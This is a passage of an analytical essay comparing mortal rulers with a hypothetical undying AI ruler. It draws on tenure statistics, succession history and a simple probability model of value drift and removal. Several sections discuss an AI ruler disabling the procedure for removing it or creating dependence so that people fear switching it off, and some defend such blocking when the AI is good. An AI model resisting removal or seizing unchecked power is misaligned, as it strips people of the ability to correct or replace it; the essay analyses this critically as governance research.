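The estimate that immortality would add only about four years to the average dictator's rule is Sandberg's. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he had used databases of political leaders to build a hazard model. A hazard is the chance that a ruler loses power in a given year, among rulers who still have it. He used a Cox proportional hazards model, which in a simple form is

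*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × *e*^(β*a*).

Here *t* is the number of years the ruler has held power, *a* is his age, and *h*₀ is the pattern of risk that all rulers share. The coefficient β measures how much the risk grows with age. With an estimate of β, a researcher can calculate how long rulers would last if aging added nothing to their risk. Sandberg said that average tenure was about twelve years, so by his estimate it would rise to about sixteen without the added risk from aging.

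Suppose the risk of a ruler's reign ending is the same every year. An average tenure of twelve years implies a risk of about 8% a year, and sixteen years implies about 6%. A ruler who faced a 6% risk every year would have only about one chance in 500 of lasting a century, even if he never aged.

Sandberg said that a new dictator is in great danger because he has many enemies. The danger falls as he gets rid of them, stays low for some years, and then slowly rises, partly because of age. He added that few dictators die at home in bed, and that most lose power to the dangerous people around them.

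Neatorama's *A Data Scientist Crunches the Numbers on the Lifespans of Roman Emperors* describes a Brazilian study of 175 Roman emperors, from Augustus to the fall of Constantinople in 1453. Only a quarter died peacefully. An emperor's risk of violent death was very high at first, fell once he had established himself, and rose again after about thirteen years. The researchers compared this with a study of 106 modern dictators, whose power became unstable again after 12.3 years. The later danger to emperors came largely from assassins, so an emperor who never aged would still have faced much of it.

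Sandberg called his work "a little statistical model" and does not appear to have published it, so nobody can check which leaders he counted as dictators or how sensitive the result is to his choices. The estimate also depends on everyone else behaving as before. If dictators stopped ageing, a general who had been content to wait for the dictator's death might organise a coup instead, which would shorten reigns. But officials who no longer expected a change of ruler might stay loyal longer.

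The most serious reply is that an average can hide a few extremely long reigns. One commentator suggested, purely as an illustration, that 2% of dictators might find a way to stay in power for a thousand years or more, and doubted that existing data could reveal this. If 98 dictators out of 100 ruled for sixteen years each and two ruled for a thousand, those two would account for 2,000 of the 3,568 years of dictatorship, or more than half.

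The 2% is invented, but the longest reigns make the general point plausible. Jones and Olken's list of leaders who died naturally or in accidents includes Sobhuza II of Swaziland, who had ruled for nearly 61 years, King Hussein of Jordan, who had ruled for 46, and Francisco Franco of Spain, who had ruled for 36. Ageing is a minor danger to an ordinary dictator compared with coups and assassins, but it may be the only remaining threat to the rule of the few who, like these three, have dealt with those dangers. No data can show how long such rulers would last without ageing, because all of them aged.

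In the conference paper *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He tested three explanations. The evidence favoured two of them, that medicine keeps dictators alive longer and that they have become better at staying in power. It gave less support to the third, that they take power later in life. Nyrup associates older dictators with lower growth, more repression and more international conflict.

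Any harm from long rule would count against an undying ruler if it came from time in power, but not if it came from old age. The studies disagree about which is the cause. Millemaci and colleagues cite work by Richard Jong-A-Pin and Jochen Mierau, who found that growth worsens as autocrats get older, perhaps because they have less future to plan for. An ageless ruler would not have that problem. Millemaci and colleagues also cite Christopher Clague and others, who thought that autocrats with long tenures tended to protect property better. But Jones and Olken found that neither a leader's age nor his time in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall after his death. If power steadily corrupted rulers, growth should have tended to recover after the longest reigns. With only 57 deaths to study, Jones and Olken could easily have missed a modest effect, and a few decades in office are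 little guide to the effects of centuries in power.

Sandberg proposed a term limit, perhaps of a century, for people who might hold the same job indefinitely. The same limit on an AI ruler would bring back succession on a fixed date, along with the need to find a good successor.

### Which ways of losing power remain

Jones and Olken also counted how leaders lost power, which makes it possible to ask how many lost it in ways that an AI ruler also could. Their figures include democracies, but an unchecked ruler would by definition face no binding elections or term limits.

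| How leaders left office, 1945–2000 | Leaders | Would an unchecked, undying AI face this? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost an election | 310 | No |
| Reached a term limit | 178 | No |
| Retired voluntarily | 131 | Only if it chose to step down |
| Lost power to a coup or other forced removal | 222 | Yes |
| Died by assassination | 28 | Yes, but an attacker would have to reach every copy |
| Died in an accident | 12 | Yes, though copies in several places would reduce the risk |
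| Died of natural causes | 65 | No |
| Other | 225 | Depends on the cause |

Natural deaths account for only about one in eighteen of all exits from power, and a fifth of exits by death in office or forced removal. Agelessness would therefore have kept few of these leaders in power for long. But a human dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may turn on him. An AI that could do most of their work itself might face much less danger from them, so the rates at which human rulers lose power could greatly overstate its chance of losing power.

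An undying AI ruler would still face other dangers. A rival state could attack its data centres, its technicians could cut off its electricity, and whoever trained it could install a successor model. These risks need not grow with the AI's age, but each might last as long as the AI did. At a constant risk of 1% a year, a ruler would have about a 37% chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting that long, it would have to keep the yearly risk to about 0.07%.

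Coups against human rulers may remove bad rulers slightly more often than good ones. Jones and Olken cite research by John Londregan and Keith Poole, who found that high growth makes coups less likely, although other researchers found that growth does little to predict how long leaders last. A dictator who ruins the economy may therefore be somewhat more likely to be removed than one who doesn't.

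If an AI ruler were very hard to overthrow, even that weak form of selective removal would disappear. The people most able to replace it might also do so for reasons unrelated to how well it governed, such as the cost of running it. Developers already retire models for such reasons, and a good ruler would be no safer from such a decision than a bad one.

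## Corporations, churches and republics that outlive their members

Many offices and organisations do not age as human rulers do. Lawyers have long treated crowns, churches and companies as able to last for ever, although every person in them dies. The history of these bodies shows how succession can become routine and what tends to happen to their aims over centuries.

### An office that does not die

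In *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that because monarchs and even whole assemblies die, peace requires an "artificial eternity of life", by which he meant the right of succession. Without it, subjects would return to a war of all against all as soon as their monarch died.

Hobbes thought a democracy had no succession problem, since an assembly of everyone lasts as long as the people do. An aristocratic assembly can elect someone whenever a member dies. Monarchy is the hard case because the ruler's death leaves nobody with authority to appoint a successor. Hobbes therefore gave the choice to the living monarch, who could leave the crown to anyone. If he left no instructions, custom would decide, and without a custom, people should assume that he preferred his own children.

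Rules of royal succession were meant to prevent a struggle over the throne, not to produce a good king. Hobbes admitted that the crown might pass to an infant or to someone who could not tell good from evil, and answered that a guardian could govern instead. If Hobbes's rule that a sovereign chooses his own successor were applied to AI, the ruling model would choose the model that replaced it.

The historian Ernst Kantorowicz traced a related idea in *The King's Two Bodies* (1957). Tudor lawyers held that a king had a natural body and a body politic, and that only the natural body could be young, ill or dead. In 1561 they used this idea to uphold a lease that Edward VI had granted as a boy, on the ground that a king, as king, is never under age. When a king died, his body politic passed at once to his heir. In 1642 Parliament used the distinction against Charles I, raising an army in the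 king's name to fight him.

A corporation applies the same separation to a group. It owns property and owes debts in its own name, so a college need not transfer its land when a fellow dies. Lawyers call this perpetual succession. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone compared a corporation to the Thames, which remains the same river although its water is always changing.

Separating the office from its holder settles which powers pass to the next holder and when, but someone still has to choose that holder, who may be bad. An undying AI ruler would not need the separation while it stayed in office. But if a successor model replaced it, the same legal idea would give the new model all the old one's powers on its first day.

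### The papacy

A pope rules the Catholic Church for life, and no court can overrule him, so the papacy comes unusually close to the unchecked rule that the succession objection describes. For its first thousand years, the Church had no settled way of choosing a pope, and Roman nobles and German emperors often interfered. Nicholas II gave cardinals the leading role in elections in 1059. In 1179, after disputed elections produced rival popes, a council under Alexander III required a two-thirds majority.

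That rule let a stubborn minority block an election. After Clement IV died in 1268, the cardinals took almost three years to agree, even though the people of Viterbo locked them in, cut their food and reportedly took the roof off. They chose Gregory X, who made confinement mandatory in 1274. After three days without a result, the cardinals would get only one dish at each meal, and after five more days only bread, water and wine. His successors suspended the confinement requirement, another vacancy of more than two years followed, and Celestine V restored it in 1294.

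Popes still adjust the rules for electing their successors. In 1996 John Paul II allowed cardinals to elect by simple majority after about thirty failed ballots, which gave a bare majority a reason to wait instead of compromising. Benedict XVI restored the two-thirds requirement in 2007.

These rules made it easier to elect a pope but provided no way to remove a bad one. In 1378 the cardinals elected Urban VI, who soon turned on them with violent abuse. Since they could not lawfully depose him, they declared that a Roman mob had forced their choice, and elected someone else. Urban refused to leave, and the Church had two and eventually three rival popes until a council ended the schism in 1417.

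The papacy and its claim to descend from Saint Peter have persisted, but some of what popes teach has changed. In 1864 Pius IX condemned the view that everyone is free to profess whichever religion he thinks true. In 1965 the bishops of the Second Vatican Council, with Paul VI's approval, declared religious freedom a human right. Catholic theologians disagree about whether this was a reversal or a development, but the condemnation and the later declaration came from different people. Popes also lost their Italian territories, though not by choice. The Italian army took Rome in 1870.

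A pope cannot name his successor, but he chooses the cardinals who will elect one. Francis had appointed about four fifths of the cardinals who elected Leo XIV in 2025. A pope therefore has some influence over the succession without creating an heir who might want him dead.

### Venice and the doge

Venetian nobles protected themselves from bad rulers by taking away most of the ruler's power. In *Doge*, Mutinelli describes the early doges as governing like sovereigns and treating foreign princes as equals. Later doges had to swear an oath that listed what they could not do, and the nobles revised it between reigns. They beheaded one doge, Marino Falier, in 1355 for plotting to seize full power.

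From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, Venetian nobles elected doges by a ten-round procedure. It began with all members of the Great Council aged thirty or over, about 480 men in 1268, and each round produced the group that acted in the next. *Electing the Doge of Venice* (Mowbray and Gollmann, 2007) analyses the procedure mathematically.

| Round | Method | Number chosen | Approvals needed |
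|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 | – |
| 2 | Lot | 9 | – |
| 3 | Vote | 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 | – |
| 5 | Vote | 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 | – |
| 7 | Vote | 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 | – |
| 9 | Vote | 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote | The doge | 25 of 41 |

Because of the lots, nobody could know in advance which electors to bribe, while the votes kept popular candidates ahead. Mowbray and Gollmann model a council split into two disciplined factions. By their formulas, a faction with 60% of a large council would win only about two thirds of the time, whereas it would always win under simple majority voting. In a council of 480, a minority of 138 would more often than not force the majority to negotiate at some stage. Real nobles had looser loyalties than those in the model, but a majority that could not be sure of winning had a reason to compromise.

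The city also had a caretaker government ready. According to a medieval account that Fordham University reproduces, six councillors stayed in the palace for the seventeen days between Doge Zeno's death in 1268 and the election of his successor.

The 75 doges elected this way served for an average of 6.85 years, compared with 11.35 years for the 43 doges before them and 19.85 years for English monarchs who came to the throne in the same centuries. Mowbray and Gollmann cite a historian's view that the electors preferred older men because a doge served for life, and a bad choice would not last long if the man was old. Electors could not limit a mistake this way if the ruler did not age.

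The same families kept control of Venice as doges changed. In 1297 the nobles made it much harder for new families to join the Great Council, and 70 of the 75 doges came from families that already had a seat that year. The nobles had protection from the doge's power, but nothing in the system restrained their own power over other Venetians. Venice therefore offers little support for unchecked rule. Its nobles made succession safe by ensuring that the doge could be overruled, which meant giving up premise 2 of the objection, that nobody can overrule the ruler. The nobles, a closed class, held the remaining unchecked power for five centuries, until Napoleon's army threatened the city in 1797 and the Great Council voted to abolish the republic.

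### Companies

The East India Company was a business corporation that became a ruler. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it went on to govern much of India with its own army. Parliament ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813, stopped all its trading in 1833 and took over its territories in 1858. So for its last decades as a government, the company no longer did what it was founded to do. Its Indian subjects had no vote when its directors and officers led it into government, or when Parliament, which had power over its charter, removed it.

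Most companies are far less durable. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped. About half of any group of companies died within ten years, although estimates ranged from seven to twelve depending on the method.

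The death rate hardly changed with age, so an old company was about as likely to die in the next year as a young one. This matters for the economist Robin Hanson's use of firms and software as evidence about how AI systems would age, because it suggests that listed companies do not wear out, at least over a few decades. But a half-life of ten years still means a risk of death of about 7% a year, a hundred times the risk that would give an undying ruler an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

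A company's "death" here often means a change of owner. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of the deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. An acquired company may keep its staff, buildings and products while new owners decide its purpose. An AI ruler could end similarly, with its weights and data centres intact but someone else controlling its aims.

The constant death rate cannot hold for every company. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if it did, none of 100 million companies would be expected to last 200 years, yet several have. The builder Kongo Gumi, supposedly founded in 578, lasted until 2006. The rate fits better over shorter periods. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that 19 of 1,513 British companies survived for seventy years from 1948. A ten-year half-life would predict about twelve.

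### Constitutions

National constitutions last only a little longer than listed companies. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counts 792 constitutions in independent states since 1789, with an average lifespan of 17 years. It estimates that half end by age 18 and only 19% reach age 50. Unlike companies, constitutions seem to become safer with age. Their risk of ending peaks at about age 15 and then declines steadily, according to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law.

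Elkins and colleagues argue that the main threat to a constitution is an ambitious leader who wants more power than it allows. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have stopped President Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so in 1937 he annulled it and wrote another. A constitution that is easy to amend tends to last longer, because a leader or a changing society can alter it without discarding it. According to The Local, Ginsburg and Melton think this is why Norway's constitution has lasted two centuries, when only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have lasted even one.

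Amendments usually change little. Across 92 features of the texts, amended constitutions had a correlation of 0.98 with the previous version, while new constitutions had a correlation of 0.53 with the ones they replaced. But enough amendments can transform a constitution without formally replacing it. Chile's 1980 constitution, which General Pinochet commissioned to entrench his dictatorship, remained in force under democracy in heavily amended form.

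If AI rulers followed this pattern, people would be more likely to eventually discard a ruler whose weights were locked against any change. Allowing retraining would help the ruler survive, but each change could move its aims further from those that made it worth keeping. But the evidence comes from documents that people interpret and enforce, and an AI that enforced its own rule might be much harder to discard.

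### Same name, different purpose

Francis of Assisi founded a religious order whose members were to own nothing, individually or together. In the Testament he dictated shortly before his death in 1226, he forbade the friars to add explanations to his rule or to say that its words meant anything but their plain sense. By then the order had thousands of members, who needed houses and books. In 1230 the friars asked Pope Gregory IX, who had been Francis's friend, whether the Testament bound them. Gregory said it did not, partly because Francis could not bind his successors, and he let agents handle money for the friars.

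In 1245 Innocent IV made the papacy the legal owner of most of what the Franciscan friars used, so that they could live in well-stocked houses without owning anything. A minority, the Spirituals, demanded real poverty, and in 1318 the Church burned four of them at Marseille. John XXII then gave up papal ownership of most of the friars' goods, and in 1323 he declared it heresy to maintain that Christ and his apostles had owned nothing, a belief many friars regarded as the basis of their way of life. Disputes about poverty continued until Leo X formally divided the order in 1517.

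The friars still knew in 1230 what Francis had wanted. Many who had known him were alive, and they had his words in writing. But the order's size and work had changed, which made it harder to obey him literally. An AI ruler with a perfect memory of its founding instructions could face the same pressure, and whoever had authority to interpret those instructions could alter its purpose without changing their wording.

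The March of Dimes changed its purpose because it had achieved its original one. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938, as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. It paid for Jonas Salk's research, and in 1955 a large trial showed that his vaccine worked. The foundation had a national network of volunteers and was very good at raising money, and its leaders did not want to disband it. In 1958 they announced a new focus on birth defects and arthritis. It now works on the health of mothers and babies.

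The leaders chose the new aim openly, so this was not value drift. It was probably a good choice, and donors who disliked it could stop giving. Subjects could not withdraw their support so easily from an AI ruler appointed to get them through a war or a famine. When the emergency ended, a ruler that wanted to continue could find another worthy purpose, as the foundation did.

### Limits on rule by the dead

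English judges developed the rule against perpetuities from the late seventeenth century onwards to stop landowners controlling property long after their deaths. In its classic form, the rule voids a gift of property unless the recipient's right to it is certain to be settled, if ever, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the gift was made. A man can leave a farm to his first grandchild to reach 21, but not to his first descendant to become a doctor, who might be born three centuries later.

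The rule measures time by human lives, so if an undying AI could count as the "someone alive", the period would never end. Legislators have loosened the rule anyway. England now allows 125 years for most trusts, and South Dakota has abolished the limit.

Charities can last indefinitely, so courts use a different doctrine for them, called cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". When a charity's purpose becomes impossible or impractical, a judge can redirect its money to a similar one. Francis Jackson of Boston left money to turn public opinion against slavery. Slavery had been abolished by the time a Massachusetts court ruled on his bequest in 1867, so the court redirected the money to help freed slaves. Courts do not apply cy-près merely because the money could do more good elsewhere. In 1986 a California court refused to let Beryl Buck's fortune be spent outside Marin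 County, one of the richest counties in the United States, although poorer places needed it more.

Cy-près needs a judge who is independent of the charity. An unchecked AI ruler would have to decide for itself whether its founding purpose still made sense.

Thomas Jefferson wanted a much stricter limit. In a letter to James Madison (1789), he argued that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it but may not burden those who come after them. Using the French naturalist Buffon's table of deaths, he calculated that in a society with the same number of births every year, half of the people over 21 at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. After that, most of the adults who had agreed to a debt or a law would be gone, so he concluded that every debt, law and constitution should expire. By coincidence, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton report in *The Endurance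 of National Constitutions* that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years.

Jefferson considered the reply that a new generation can always repeal old laws, but thought it inadequate because factions, bribery and unequal representation can stop a majority from getting its way. If laws expired automatically, they would need support to continue, rather than surviving whenever their opponents failed to organise. Subjects of an unchecked ruler would not even have the power to repeal laws.

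Madison's reply of February 1790, which the University of Chicago Press reprints, argued that governments that expired at fixed dates would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage harmful factions and risk leaving the country with no government at all. In a passage that *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes, he also argued that the living owe the dead for the improvements they left, and can meet that obligation only by carrying out the wishes of those who made them. A defender of an undying ruler could use both arguments. But an obligation for past improvements does not establish a duty to obey a ruler forever, and Madison was defending laws that people could still repeal.

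The defender might also say that an AI is not a dead hand. Jefferson wrote in an 1824 letter that rights belong to persons and that the dead are not even things. Unlike a dead lawmaker, an AI could hear new evidence and respond to what people now want. This difference is real, but if the AI's builders had fixed its deepest aims, those aims would go on governing people long after the builders died, and the AI, like the trustee of an old will, could choose only how to pursue them.

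### What renewal by mortal members does

People who join an old institution bring opinions formed in a different time from its founders'. The bishops who accepted religious freedom in 1965 had lived through fascism and communism, which Pius IX had not. This turnover makes an institution less faithful to its original aims but also gives it a way to correct them. A single AI ruler could also change its mind, but it would have no successors who took office already disagreeing with it.

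Members also disagree with one another. The 41 electors of a doge had different families, friends and interests, so a mistake that appealed to one might not appeal to the 25 needed to elect him. If an AI ruler worked through thousands of instances of the same model, they would probably share the same blind spots, and adding another would not bring a new opinion. Engineers could build a council of differently trained models instead, but that would be government by an assembly rather than by a single ruler.

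The comparison helps the defender in one way, because some of the change in old institutions happens when new members never knew the founders or don't share their commitment. A ruler that stayed the same would avoid this, so the record of churches and companies may exaggerate how quickly an AI's aims would shift. That record is a less useful guide to changes caused by new circumstances, as the Franciscans' were, or by outsiders with power over the institution, like the Parliament that dismantled the East India Company.

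An institution made of mortals also has to keep recruiting. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand members in the United States in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful, because too few people wanted to join. Refusing to join is a weak check and does not reliably pick out bad institutions, but it means that a church or company cannot last long without some people's continuing consent. An AI ruler that could run its own administration and maintain its own hardware would not need recruits.

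## A simple model of mortal, undying and replaceable rulers

The history of emperors, popes and companies suggests that replacing a ruler and keeping one are both risky, but not how the two risks compare. Simple arithmetic helps compare them. The inputs are invented round numbers, so the results only show what would follow if those numbers were true.

The model puts every ruler in one of two states, good or bad, and assigns a probability to each move between them. If those probabilities depend only on the present state, the model is a Markov chain. Klimm (2022), in *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, fitted one to data on countries' political regimes from 1800 to 2018 and estimated characteristic lifetimes of 244 years for democracies and 69 for autocracies. Nobody has similar data on AI rulers, so a model that includes them needs invented inputs.

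| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Probability that a new ruler is good | 0.7 |
| *L* | Length of a mortal ruler's reign | 20 years |
| *T* | Period under study | 1,000 years |
| *d* | Yearly risk that a good ruler drifts and becomes bad | 0, then 0.001 |
| *b* | Yearly chance that people remove a bad ruler | 0.05 |
| *g* | Yearly chance that people remove a good ruler | 0, then 0.05 |

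The value of *p* is a little kinder to heirs than Woods's grades, which put 38% of European monarchs among the clearly incapable.

### A line of mortal rulers

Suppose the first ruler is good. Each successor is bad with probability 1 − *p*, or 0.3, so on average the first bad ruler is successor number 1/0.3, or 3.33. Every reign before his lasts *L* years, so he takes power after an average of

*L* / (1 − *p*) = 20 / 0.3 ≈ 67 years.

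The number of handovers before a bad ruler follows a geometric distribution. QuantEcon's *Memoryless Distributions* explains that this is the only memoryless distribution over whole numbers, meaning that the time already waited does not help predict how much longer the wait will be. People who have had four good rulers in a row are no safer from a bad one than people who have had only one good ruler.

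The chance that five rulers in a row are good, as in Rome from Nerva to Marcus Aurelius, is *p*⁵, or 17%. But a line of 50 rulers would contain an average of between two and three runs of at least five good ones. Chance alone would therefore produce a golden age somewhere in a long history, even if nobody had found a good way of choosing heirs.

In 1,000 years there are *n* = *T*/*L* = 50 reigns. On average 70% of them are good, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is

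√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.21/50) ≈ 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points. About 95% of such lines would have good rulers for between 57% and 83% of the time. People under a mortal line can thus expect about 300 bad years in 1,000, in many separate pieces.

### A single undying ruler

An undying ruler that never drifts is equivalent to a single draw: all 1,000 years are good with probability 0.7, and all are bad with probability 0.3. Immortality alone therefore leaves the expected share of good years at 70%, but the standard deviation is √0.21, or about 46 percentage points. It replaces an average of 300 scattered bad years with a 30% chance of 1,000 consecutive bad years.

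Someone who cared only about the expected number of good years would be indifferent between the two arrangements. One advantage of the undying ruler is that a person has a 70% chance of never living under a bad ruler, compared with 24% for someone who lives through four reigns of a mortal line. But the undying ruler also raises the chance of never living under a good ruler, from below 1% to 30%. Another reason to prefer the mortal line is that a thousand bad years in a row could do damage that later good rule could not repair.

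Value drift makes the undying ruler worse on average too. Let the yearly risk *d* be 0.1%, and suppose that a ruler that turns bad stays bad. The chance that an initially good ruler is still good after *t* years is then *e*^(−*dt*), which falls to 37% after 1,000 years. Averaging over the whole period and multiplying by the chance of a good start gives an expected good share of

*p* × (1 − *e*^(−*dT*)) / (*dT*) = 0.7 × 0.632 ≈ 44%.

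Choosing the first ruler more carefully would not fully solve this. Even if an undying ruler were certain to start good, its expected share would be 63%, below the mortal line's 70%. To do better than the mortal line over 1,000 years, it would also need a drift risk below about 1 in 1,300 a year.

For a good ruler to have a 95% chance of staying good for all 1,000 years, *e*^(−*dT*) must equal 0.95, so *d* must be 0.0513/1,000, or about 1 in 19,500 a year. Observers would need to see about 58,000 years of rule without drift to be 95% confident that the risk was that low. Copies running side by side could supply those years faster, but only if they drifted independently, and experiments that measure drift in current models don't put them through anything like centuries of government.

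### Rulers whom people can replace

Now suppose that the ruler does not age and drifts at the same rate, but that people can remove it. Each replacement is good with probability *p*. A period of good rule ends when the ruler drifts, or when people remove a good ruler and get a bad one, which together happen at a yearly rate of *d* + *g*(1 − *p*). A period of bad rule ends when people remove a bad ruler and get a good one, at a rate of *bp*. In the long run the two kinds of change must be equally frequent, so the good share *s* satisfies

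*s* × (*d* + *g*(1 − *p*)) = (1 − *s*) × *bp*,

which gives

*s* = *bp* / (*bp* + *d* + *g*(1 − *p*)).

If people remove only bad rulers, at 5% a year, *s* is 0.035/0.036, or 97%. If they remove rulers at 5% a year whatever their quality, *s* is 0.035/0.051, or 69%.

| Bad rulers removed each year | Good rulers removed each year | Average period of good rule | Average period of bad rule | Long-run good share |
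|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 1,000 years | 29 years | 97% |
| 5% | 1% | 250 years | 29 years | 90% |
| 5% | 5% | 63 years | 29 years | 69% |
| 0% | 0% | 1,000 years | Endless | 0% (44% over the first 1,000 years) |
| 0% | 5% | 63 years | Endless | 0% (4% over the first 1,000 years) |

Periods of bad rule are equally short in the first three rows, so the whole difference between 97% and 69% comes from what happens to good rulers. Removal that ignores quality replaces good rulers too, each time with a 30% chance of a bad successor, while selective removal takes that chance only when the current ruler is already bad.

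Without drift, the ratio of good years to bad ones is

(*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (*b* / *g*).

Replacing every ruler twice as fast leaves this ratio unchanged. The good share depends on how much more often people remove bad rulers than good ones. Death removes both at the same rate, so *b*/*g* is 1 and the good share stays at 70%. If people removed bad rulers twice as often as good ones, the good share would rise to 82%, and if ten times as often, to 96%.

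Selective removal also reduces the need to choose well. If only one new ruler in ten were good, removing bad rulers at 5% a year would still produce good rule 83% of the time, because people would keep replacing bad rulers until they found a good one and keep that one. This result gives numerical support to Popper's (1988) requirement, in *From the archives*, that people in any state be able to get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed.

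There is some evidence that removing rulers helps even without free elections. Besley and Kudamatsu (2007), in *Making Autocracy Work*, studied the "selectorate", the insiders on whom an autocrat depends and who can depose him. They found higher leadership turnover in economically successful autocracies than in unsuccessful ones. This fits their theory that autocracies do well when insiders can dismiss leaders who perform badly, though turnover alone does not show that insiders removed the right leaders.

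### When a bad ruler can block removal

The 97% depends on bad rulers being removable. If a bad ruler can always block its removal, *b* is zero, and the first period of bad rule never ends. The worst case in the table is a system in which good rulers accept dismissal and bad ones refuse it. People then keep replacing good rulers until they get a bad one, which they can't remove. Over 1,000 years, such a system produces good rule only 4% of the time, far less than a system with no removal.

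Occasional blocking also does serious damage. Suppose that in each year a bad ruler has a 5% chance of losing office and a 1% chance of permanently disabling the removal procedure. Each bad ruler has a one-in-six chance of disabling the procedure before losing office. Some removed rulers are followed by other bad rulers, who may also disable it, so 22% of periods of bad rule become permanent. If the first ruler is good, permanent bad rule has about a 19% chance of beginning within 1,000 years and is certain to begin eventually.

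Besley and Kudamatsu's theory explains how a ruler can achieve this without defeating anyone by force. Insiders will dismiss a bad leader only if they expect to keep their own power afterwards, so they will put up with him if his fall might let outsiders take over. Besley and Kudamatsu also cite an explanation that autocrats such as Mobutu in Zaire lasted so long because they could bribe loyalists and punish plotters. An AI ruler could create a similar dependence if the country's hospitals, banks and power stations ran on it, because even people who knew it had turned bad might be afraid to switch it off.

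A good AI might also disable the removal procedure, to protect the country from a mistaken dismissal. In the model, this usually reduces the time the country spends under good rule. If people wrongly remove good rulers at a rate of 1% a year, the country still has good rule 90% of the time, compared with 63% under a ruler that starts good, drifts at 0.1% a year and cannot be removed. Over 1,000 years, blocking removal increases the time under good rule only if the ruler really is good at the start and its risk of drifting is below roughly 1 in 6,000 a year.

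### How the assumptions bias the results

Twenty years is a long reign by historical standards. Morris (2025), in *May the King Live For Ever*, found that 4,991 reigns from West Africa to Mongolia averaged 13.3 years. With that figure, the first bad ruler would come after 44 years instead of 67, and the mortal line's good share would vary slightly less because more reigns would fit into 1,000 years.

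Assuming that every reign lasts equally long has the opposite effect, making the standard deviation too small. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* reports that Chinese emperors' reigns ended at a constant rate for over two thousand years, with a half-life of ten years. *Brittle power* (Khmaladze, Brownrigg and Haywood, 2007) found that Roman reigns followed the same kind of distribution. The Brazilian study of emperors' deaths, however, found that the risk of violent death fell and later rose. If reigns ended at a constant rate and averaged 20 years, the standard deviation would be 9 points instead of 6.5. With Morris's shorter average it would be about 7.4, so the two errors largely cancel, and neither affects the 70%.

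The model also treats each mortal ruler's quality as independent of the last one's, which may make the mortal line look too steady. If good rulers tended to have good successors, good and bad periods would both last longer. With a correlation of 0.5 between one ruler and the next, the first bad ruler would come after 133 years on average, and the standard deviation would rise to about 11 points.

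The model makes mortal rulers look better than they are, because it assumes they never go bad during a reign, as Xuanzong of Tang and Qianlong both did. If good human rulers had a 2% chance of going bad each year, the share of time the mortal line spends under a good ruler would fall from 70% to 58%. Death would still limit the loss, because each new reign starts with a fresh draw.

The model assumes that handovers do no harm, which also favours the mortal line. Kokkonen and Sundell's *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) used the natural deaths of monarchs in 28 states over 800 years to show that successions substantially increased the risk of civil war. In Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, they conclude that uncertainty about the succession is a worse problem than an untalented heir. They quote the philosopher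 al-Ghazali, who thought a century of a sultan's tyranny less damaging than a year of his subjects' tyranny over one another. Few people would accept that ratio today, but anyone who did would prefer even a bad undying ruler to a line whose handovers caused one year of anarchy per century. The harm from handovers matters much less under selective removal, where they happen only about once in 720 years, than in a mortal line, where they happen every 20.

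The thousand-year period puts the undying ruler at a disadvantage because it gives drift so long to act. Arbesman (2011) found in *The Life-Spans of Empires* that an empire's risk of collapse does not depend on its age, and Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* gives the average lifetime of the 41 empires he studied as 220 years. At that rate, only about 1% would last 1,000 years. Over 220 years, the undying ruler with drift would be good for 63% of the time, compared with 44% over 1,000 years.

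Counting good and bad years may be unfair to an AI as well, because it ignores how much each good year is worth. If an AI's good years were worth twice as much as a human ruler's, and its bad years were no worse, being good 44% of the time would produce more value in good years than the mortal line's 70%. But greater competence would probably make a bad AI more harmful too. The model also assumes that a bad undying ruler never improves by itself, which may make permanent rule look worse than it is.

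Replacement probably has benefits that the model leaves out. In the model, replacing one good ruler with another brings no gain. *Electoral Turnovers*, by Marx, Pons and Rollet, compares countries where the incumbent narrowly lost a national election with countries where the incumbent narrowly won, and finds that a change of government improved several measures of national performance. This evidence comes from elected governments, so it may not apply to an AI with unchecked power.

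The model is too favorable to replaceable AI rulers because it assumes that a bad ruler's replacement is as likely to be good as any other new ruler. If the same developers built both with the same methods, the replacement might share the fault that got its predecessor removed. If only one in five replacements for a bad ruler were good, the long-run good share under selective removal would fall from 97% to 91%, and if every replacement had the same fault, removal would achieve nothing.

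## Whether copying a good AI ruler keeps it good

In the model, a good undying ruler needed a yearly drift risk below about 1 in 19,500 to have a 95% chance of staying good for a thousand years. Copying an AI ruler's file does not guarantee that the ruler meets this standard, though a defender of AI rule may think it does because a file can be copied forever without changing. Engineers probably can preserve a file for a thousand years, but exact copies of a ruler can still behave differently from the original, and the original may not have been good.

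### Keeping the weights exact

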